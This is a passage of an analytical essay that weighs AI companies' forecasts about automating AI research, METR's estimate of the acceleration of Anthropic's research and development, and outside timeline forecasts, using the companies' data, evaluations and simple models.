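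OpenAI's definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but its written announcement gives no success rate for tasks that long, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The October figures allow a rough guess. Agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of those twice as long, so the ratio of successes to failures fell by a little over a third. If that ratio fell by the same proportion with each of two more doublings, from about six hours to 24, the success rate would be about 18%.

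An intern can be useful even if it fails that often. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and it takes an hour to give the task to an agent and check the result. The researcher saves time overall if the agent succeeds on more than one task in six. At 35%, ten such tasks would take ten hours of supervision and save 21 hours of work. But if supervising each task took three hours, the researcher would lose time.

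OpenAI's definition doesn't require agents to work alone either, since it describes an intern working "under human direction". Human interns also ask questions and make mistakes. So the interventions don't disprove OpenAI's claim, though they mean researchers had to stay involved. A system that succeeded one time in six could also meet the definition, which requires only that it "can" do tasks lasting a few days.

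OpenAI's staff seem to think the agents are at least as useful as an intern. In a small internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In a separate survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. Both results reflect hypothetical choices by people who work for the company.

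The agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions but built only 29% of the environments that researchers requested for training or testing models. Some researchers complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced sloppy work that someone had to check closely before running it on a larger scale.

As Gear Live (2026) noted, OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and judged whether it had met the goal. OpenAI had also dropped Pachocki's original requirement that the AI interns speed up researchers.

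An outside test would measure completed tasks instead of usage. An evaluator would randomly select tasks that researchers had assigned, so that OpenAI couldn't pick only its successes, and would include enough multi-day tasks to report their results separately. Human interns would do some of the same tasks, which would replace estimates of how long the tasks take people with measurements and show how often people fail. Researchers would grade the work without knowing whether an agent or an intern had done it, and the evaluator would record how much help each had received.

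The evaluator and OpenAI would also have to agree on a pass mark beforehand, because the definition doesn't include one. A random sample of 200 tasks would usually be enough to measure the success rate to within about 7 percentage points, and a sample of 50 to within about 14.

### An outside test of whole research projects

Outside researchers have run a harder test, in which agents had to carry out an entire project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that wasn't public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

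Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer could submit dozens and report only those that were accepted.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional credit for chips to run experiments.

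The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to repair one bug in the software that ran the agents. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. Most of the team's collaborators had expected worse. Before the experiment, nine of eleven had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

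The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They were criticized for hard-to-follow writing and a poor choice of experiments.

The agents' initial ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no approach of that kind would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

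More feedback didn't help much. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and software for running agents, and saw many of the same failures. This makes it less likely that the result was due to one model or badly designed software.

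Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They published reviews and logs so that others could check their interpretation. The models in the study are no longer the best available, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

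The result is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because the agents failed at deciding what to try next and when to start again, and an intern's supervisor makes those decisions. Someone who checked on the agent after five hours and told it to use more data might have prevented the worst mistakes. But an automated researcher has to make such decisions itself, so the result is fairly strong evidence that AI couldn't do that job in mid-2026.

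How much this slows AI progress is less clear. Much of the work of improving models is raising a known score, which agents do well. If companies can make most of their progress that way, agents' weak judgement on open-ended questions will slow them less than these grades suggest.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025. He said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months, or by March 2026. He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and make the main design choices.

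He didn't say whose code he meant, but the natural reading is all code, or at least all code in the software industry. On that reading he was clearly wrong. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai said AI was generating well over 30% of new code at Google, which had better access to AI than almost any other employer. In October 2026, more than a year after the first deadline, Google DeepMind reported only that AI wrote more than 75% of its production code.

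In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Whether he was right about Anthropic depends on whether one counts only code merged into the company's shared software or also scripts and experiments that people may run once and throw away.

Counting temporary scripts can greatly change AI's measured share of code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines, 800 of them written by AI, and also uses 4,000 lines of temporary scripts, all written by AI. AI wrote 80% of the merged code but 96% of all the code. Both figures are correct, but the first is a better guide to how much of the lasting work AI has taken over. Pichai's more recent statement that AI influences almost all of Google's code is an even weaker claim, because AI can influence code that a person writes.

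| Whose code | AI's share | Did AI reach 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code worldwide | No reliable count | Almost certainly not |
| Google | Well over 30% in April 2025 | Very unlikely |
| Anthropic, merged code | More than 80% in May 2026 | Probably not |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more, according to its leaders | Possibly |

Amodei's forecast that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 failed by every count except perhaps the last. He was right that AI's share would rise, though. Claude had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, so his forecast was closer to the truth than a prediction that the share would stay small.

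### Can AI do a software engineer's job?

At Davos, Amodei made the more ambitious prediction that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. The twelve months end on 20 January 2027, about seven weeks from now.

Besides writing code, engineers work out what a program needs to do, fit changes into an existing system, test them and fix what breaks. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the job it can do. A better measure is how often it can complete an assignment without help.

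The best evidence for Amodei's prediction comes from work that agents start from scratch. Agents did all the engineering for two research projects in the shadow evaluations, and an agent built and published an iPhone app in an earlier experiment by the same group.

Agents do worse inside a large company's existing systems. At OpenAI, they fail most two-to-four-hour assignments and complete only 25% of assignments to write code that serves models to users. A change to such a system has to work with a lot of other code, and the person who assigned the work may know things nobody has written down.

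The success rate an employer needs also matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google 80% of the time. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours at the same success rate.

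The two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable, because METR times programmers with good general skills, while an expert in the particular software may work up to ten times faster. A job that takes someone at OpenAI 16 minutes could take an outsider as long as 2 hours 40 minutes. Most of the gap might therefore come from how people measure the tasks. But software engineers work on their own employer's software, so the companies' data are the better test of Amodei's forecast.

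AI now writes most of the code and can complete some whole projects, but it doesn't reliably do most of an engineer's assignments. Unless that changes by 20 January, Amodei's forecast will have been too early. He said "might", so missing the date wouldn't show that his view was unreasonable.

### Altman's "novel insights"

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This forecast is easier to meet than the ones about code, because a few confirmed examples in any field are enough.

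Mathematics provides the clearest examples, because others can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle system together solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 728 in an online collection. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to trust either company about the reasoning.

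OpenAI has since announced more ambitious results. In August it reported advances on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. In September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, it added two results on the gaps between prime numbers. Announcements like these are weaker evidence than proofs that a computer or independent mathematicians have checked, because long proofs can contain unnoticed mistakes. Altman's forecast doesn't depend on these results, since one sound proof of something new is enough to fulfill it.

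There are also some signs that AI is contributing new ideas to AI research itself. OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with all of these ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, one pretraining researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

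Altman's forecast came true, but it didn't require an insight to be a new question or theory. By that stricter standard, which is close to the one Hassabis set at Davos, answering somebody else's question wouldn't count, and there is much less evidence that AI has met it.

The forecast wasn't very bold, though, because Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying matrices a month before Altman published his essay. Newer models can write a proof by reasoning through the problem, without AlphaEvolve's automatic scoring. That is a real advance, but if AlphaEvolve's method counts as a novel insight, systems that can produce novel insights had already arrived when the essay came out.

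### How to judge powerful AI by early 2027

If "early 2027" in Anthropic's web summary means January to March, its forecast of powerful AI comes due on 31 March 2027. Anthropic defines powerful AI as AI that can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, use the same digital tools as a remote worker, work alone on tasks lasting up to weeks, and control physical equipment through a computer.

Today's systems come closest to meeting the definition in their use of digital tools. They are also very strong at mathematics, but the definition covers most fields, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics and coding but ordinary at biology would not qualify. They fail most clearly at long, independent work. An agent that finishes about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone is far from one that people can trust with several weeks of work.

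Shadow evaluations would be a good test of the first and third parts together. Evaluators could give an AI unpublished questions from biology, engineering, mathematics and computer science, with several weeks for each question, and have the original researchers grade the results. The AI should pass only if its work is at least as good as that of the leading people in most of these fields and nobody had to rescue a project. Evaluators could test the physical part separately by having the AI run experiments through laboratory equipment.

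Higher scores on existing tests or a large rise in Anthropic's revenue wouldn't be enough to meet the definition. Neither would a system that built its successor under close human direction, though it could be enormously important for the pace of AI.

The forecast could also come true without a public release, because Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI would "emerge". A company's claim to have such a system in private would count only after outside evaluators had tested the system. If nobody has produced a system that passes by 31 March, the forecast in the web summary will have failed, but the more cautious one in Anthropic's submission to the White House will still be open.

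## Is AI already speeding up research inside the companies?

AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that most of the increase probably came from AI. METR had seen internal data that companies normally keep private. The evidence for the other two companies is weaker. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of its research in October, and OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents and how often the agents succeed.

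### What METR had access to

At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

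METR received Anthropic's test scores and figures on its training efficiency, staff, computing power and code. It also saw internal documents about research AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to hand over information in a few cases. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the data at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

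The scores included three recent, unreleased Anthropic models. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They matter because a company's public models lag behind its internal ones. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer models.

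### How a steeper line becomes 1.9x

METR's main published figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes combine many benchmarks into one score per model using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In the simplest form of this method, a model of ability *A* should score 1/(1 + *e*^(*D* − *A*)) on a test of difficulty *D*. A model should score 50% if its ability equals the difficulty, 88% if its ability is two units higher, and 99% if it is five units higher.

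The method doesn't require every model to take every test, so a company can add harder tests as its models master the old ones. It has to keep adding them, because a test on which every new model scores 99% can't show which model is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

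*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, says Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect it to Epoch's public data, so the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

Acceleration here is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores after a certain date, divided by the slope of one fitted to the scores before it. METR splits the scores at October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart, shows the later line rising by about 29 points a year. METR's ratio of 1.9 therefore implies that the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year. In other words, Anthropic gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before.

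The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so a year of recent progress could equal anywhere from 18 months to almost three years at the old pace. METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate also draws on evidence METR couldn't publish.

METR also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still gave around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

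The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If the fit allows for such a jump, he says, the slope afterward is only about 1.4 times the earlier one. Scores would then rise about 21 points a year instead of 29, and the jump of roughly eight points would account for the rest of the first year's gain. Dprkay also included a jump in the fit and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

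METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because a company can increase its computing power at a steady average rate and still put an unusual amount of it into one model. If Mythos was mostly a one-off jump, the scores of Anthropic's later models should rise more slowly than METR's line. The three unreleased models already make it hard to argue that there was only a jump, but they cover just a few months.

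Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the scores are just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic didn't redact.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, for example, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.18.

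The speed-up from AI is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. So METR's results don't imply that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, even if the pace has doubled. Other causes also contributed, and METR thinks their effect was probably large in late 2025. The table applies the same 80% to METR's wider range.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Extra pace due to AI | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
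|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

This calculation adds the causes together, but they could also multiply one another. In that case, if AI accounts for 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, its speed-up is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7, which is close to the result from adding. Both methods give a speed-up of about 70%, far above the 15–20% that Amodei gave in February 2026.

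METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted so long. The scores also began to climb faster around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI speeding up the research.

Researchers also say that AI is speeding up their work. One told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

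METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and individual gains don't fully carry over to the company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

There is good reason for such caution, because people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. Today's models are much better and Anthropic's staff have more practice with them, so AI is very unlikely to be slowing the staff down.

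### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and say which conclusions depended on it. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who saw the evidence found it ambiguous. METR's team members disagreed with one another, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to reconcile the evidence.

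Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

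That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up progress could worsen the danger METR was studying. But the company under review decided which evidence the public could see, shortly before it planned to sell shares. A reputation for rapid progress might well attract investors.

Anthropic's own public statements, however, had understated the speedup. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, so the statement was true, but readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to two. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

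McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. Evidence for the 80% would be the most useful addition, because the AECI shows how fast the models improve but not why.

The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a correct answer. METR is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at messier work. The index could overstate the models' progress if they are improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to score. It could also understate their progress. According to Rodriguez, METR has observed that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

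METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic could therefore have a large speed-up and still be well short of having an automated researcher.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

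Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", a measure it calls the R&D Automation Index. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The rise in the index may exaggerate how much more useful Claude has become, because a task counts only once Claude can do most of it from a high-level prompt. Suppose Claude saves people 45% of their time on tasks where it does large chunks under close direction, and 60% on tasks that it leads. If a quarter of all tasks move from the first group to the second, the index rises from 0% to 25%. But the average time saved rises only from 45% to about 49%, and people get through their work about 7% faster.

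The other weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model might rate a related model's work too highly, or accept a confident summary of a task that succeeded only because a person stepped in. If Anthropic also changed the rating model between February and August, some of the rise could come from a change in standards. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without knowing the models' ratings or the month the work was done.

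The index is still a rough guide to the direction of change, because a rise from almost nothing to a quarter is too large to dismiss as rating error. The rise also fits what METR heard about AI taking on more of the work. But the index measures who does the work, so it can't confirm METR's estimate of the speed-up.

### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the speed-up from public information. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone probably let an Anthropic researcher get more than twice as much research done. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree.

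He starts with a standard economics formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and writing. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of the rest. Eight times as much code, with the rest unchanged, then gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research.

That formula assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work to a moderate degree. Kwa varied this assumption and found that it hardly matters:

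| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up needed to produce 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers gain little from writing more of it, so they shift their time elsewhere. They would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller coding speed-up would explain the same increase. The implied speed-up to research overall is therefore similar in both cases.

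The weak point is the assumption that the new code is worth as much as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task, though the estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for this leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, research output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1.

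Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a nicer display for their results. Kwa assumes they divide their time to get the most research done, but people may code more just because it has become fun. On the other hand, he assumes AI helps only with code. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, his first estimate would rise to 3.2. He settles on about 2.5.

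Comparing this with METR's figure requires allowing for computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. Multiplying output by 2.5 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.6 or 1.7 times that METR's attribution implies.

The agreement is encouraging but only weak evidence, because Kwa's data are from spring, METR's estimate is for October, and the exponent is a guess. Redwood's other guess, that researchers would have to work five times faster to double progress, implies an exponent of about 0.43 and a speed-up of about 1.5. The formula also gives another reason to doubt the Slack polls. If researchers were getting 12 times as much done, progress should be almost four times as fast, which is more than METR's upper figure.

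### Evidence against a general acceleration

Epoch AI's public index shows a much steadier trend than Anthropic's. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score should have risen by nearly 30 points in a year.

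Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including the public index and METR's task lengths. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to the measures and checked which ones best predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. The cause seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, so a new training method can accelerate progress without AI doing much of the research.

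Anthropic might also have been catching up. Suppose the leading company gains its usual 15 points in a year while Anthropic goes from 10 points behind to level. Anthropic has gained 25 points, or 1.7 times as many, although the frontier has moved no faster than usual. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's speed-up does look smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR says this could be because Anthropic was catching up or because rivals' models are more closely tuned to the tests.

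Revenue totals can be misleading in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Gemini, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger part of it.

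But Epoch's steady trend doesn't refute METR's finding, because the public index leaves out unreleased models and METR's claim is about only one company. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test the catch-up explanation, expecting to undermine METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. If Anthropic keeps gaining nearly 30 points a year after passing its rivals, catching up can no longer explain its gains, and Epoch's best score will have to rise faster too.

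Naam argues that benchmarks are the wrong evidence to use. They favour tasks with a clear right answer, because a computer has to be able to mark them, and real work is messier. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's tests predicted. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed.

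His choice of an 80% success rate affects the result. In October OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those lower success rates, the length of task that agents could handle more than doubled in seven months. Agents have become much better at long tasks but remain unreliable at short ones, which makes it hard to leave them unsupervised.

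Naam's evidence is stronger against an automated researcher arriving early than against AI speeding up research now, since an assistant that often fails can still save time. He does give a good reason to doubt that useful ability grows twice as fast when progress on benchmarks does.

### Is the speed-up feeding itself?

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain or the start of continuing acceleration. In METR's July 2026 note *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models this question.

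Suppose each new model increases the company's effective research effort by 30%, but each advance takes 25% more effort than the last. Each advance then takes about 4% less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If each new model adds only 20%, each advance takes about 4% longer, and progress slows unless something else, such as more computing power, makes up the difference. These two cases would be hard to distinguish using a year of test scores, because in both of them research is faster than it would be without AI.

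Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that raises total research input about 1.6-fold a year even if AI gives no extra help. Progress could therefore stay fast even if the feedback loop between AI and AI research is too weak to sustain itself.

METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely because of diminishing returns and dependence on computing power. After seeing the internal data, it found no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks from the public version.

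## How do outside forecasts compare, and how far should the companies' own be trusted?

Some outside forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research sooner than OpenAI does, while others put comparable milestones decades later. People inside the companies know more about the newest models than any of these forecasters. That knowledge makes their claims about the present valuable, but it helps much less in predicting dates more than a year away.

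### Matching milestones before years

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI progress, uses a milestone close to the companies' own. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

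This milestone is harder than OpenAI's, because an automated AI researcher working under supervision doesn't have to be better than the best people. If the group is right, OpenAI should reach its goal before March 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

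The best match for Amodei's country of geniuses is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland and his colleagues give this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. Both forecasts are close to Amodei's February hunch of even odds by 2028 or 2029. Christiano is only partly an outsider, since he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself.

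The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, gets far later dates. In spring 2026 it asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) when AI will be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and would be later without that assumption.

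In July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To meet the second, harder definition, a system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, while OpenAI's automated researcher wouldn't have to do anything like that.

The table pairs forecasts that roughly share either a definition or a belief. Ryan Greenblatt's figure comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which he wrote before METR reported on Anthropic.

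| Forecasts compared | Main difference | Dates or odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: weakly general AI and general AI | Definition | August 2028; October 2032 | 4 years |
| Legg: minimal AGI and full AGI | Definition | 2028; 2031–2034 | 3–6 years |
| Clark and Greenblatt: fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Belief | At least 60%; just under 30% | Twice the probability |
| AI Futures Project and the institute's experts: AI that can do all office work | Belief | Around the end of 2027; 2050 | About 22 years |

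Different definitions shift these dates by three to six years, and different beliefs shift them by up to 22. The 22-year gap can't come from the experts using a harder milestone, because theirs is arguably easier. It requires AI to beat good professionals rather than the very best, though in every occupation.

That gap may have narrowed since the spring, when the experts hadn't seen METR's findings. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But even if the experts moved their date five years earlier, it would still be more than fifteen years later than the AI Futures Project's.

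Clark and Greenblatt give different odds of nearly the same event happening by the same date. Clark relied mainly on public information, so private information can't explain much of the difference. He thinks AI research is mostly the kind of hard work AI is already good at. People who expect judgement and new ideas to matter more will give lower odds.

### How METR's report moved forecasters

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, surprised professional AI forecasters. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project calculates that METR's findings imply a speed-up of about 1.7x. Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in that group, but his version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much or more in November.

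Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong and called METR's findings a big update toward expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Eli Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The AI Futures Project had been changing its dates more slowly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. By November, Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass human researchers before the date he had given in April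 for the easier milestone.

Researchers' productivity may have to far more than double for the pace of progress to double. Cotra (2026) estimates the required increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2–3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
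2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the researchers' output has to rise by the square of that, or 4–9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on about ten times.

Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold gain, close to her result. But Thomas Kwa calculated from public data that researchers would need to be only about 2.5 times as productive to produce a 1.7x speed-up. The two estimates use different formulas, and nobody has measured which is right.

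Lifland and his colleagues used several methods to turn METR's result into a date. The simplest assumes that AI's skill at choosing and designing experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending the productivity growth reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. The group also ran its existing model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it was later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May.

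The February date deserves the least weight. The model behind it gave the present situation less than a 4% chance, so it probably gets something wrong about how AI progress works, and keeping only the runs that match the present doesn't fix that. The group looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion, and it warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

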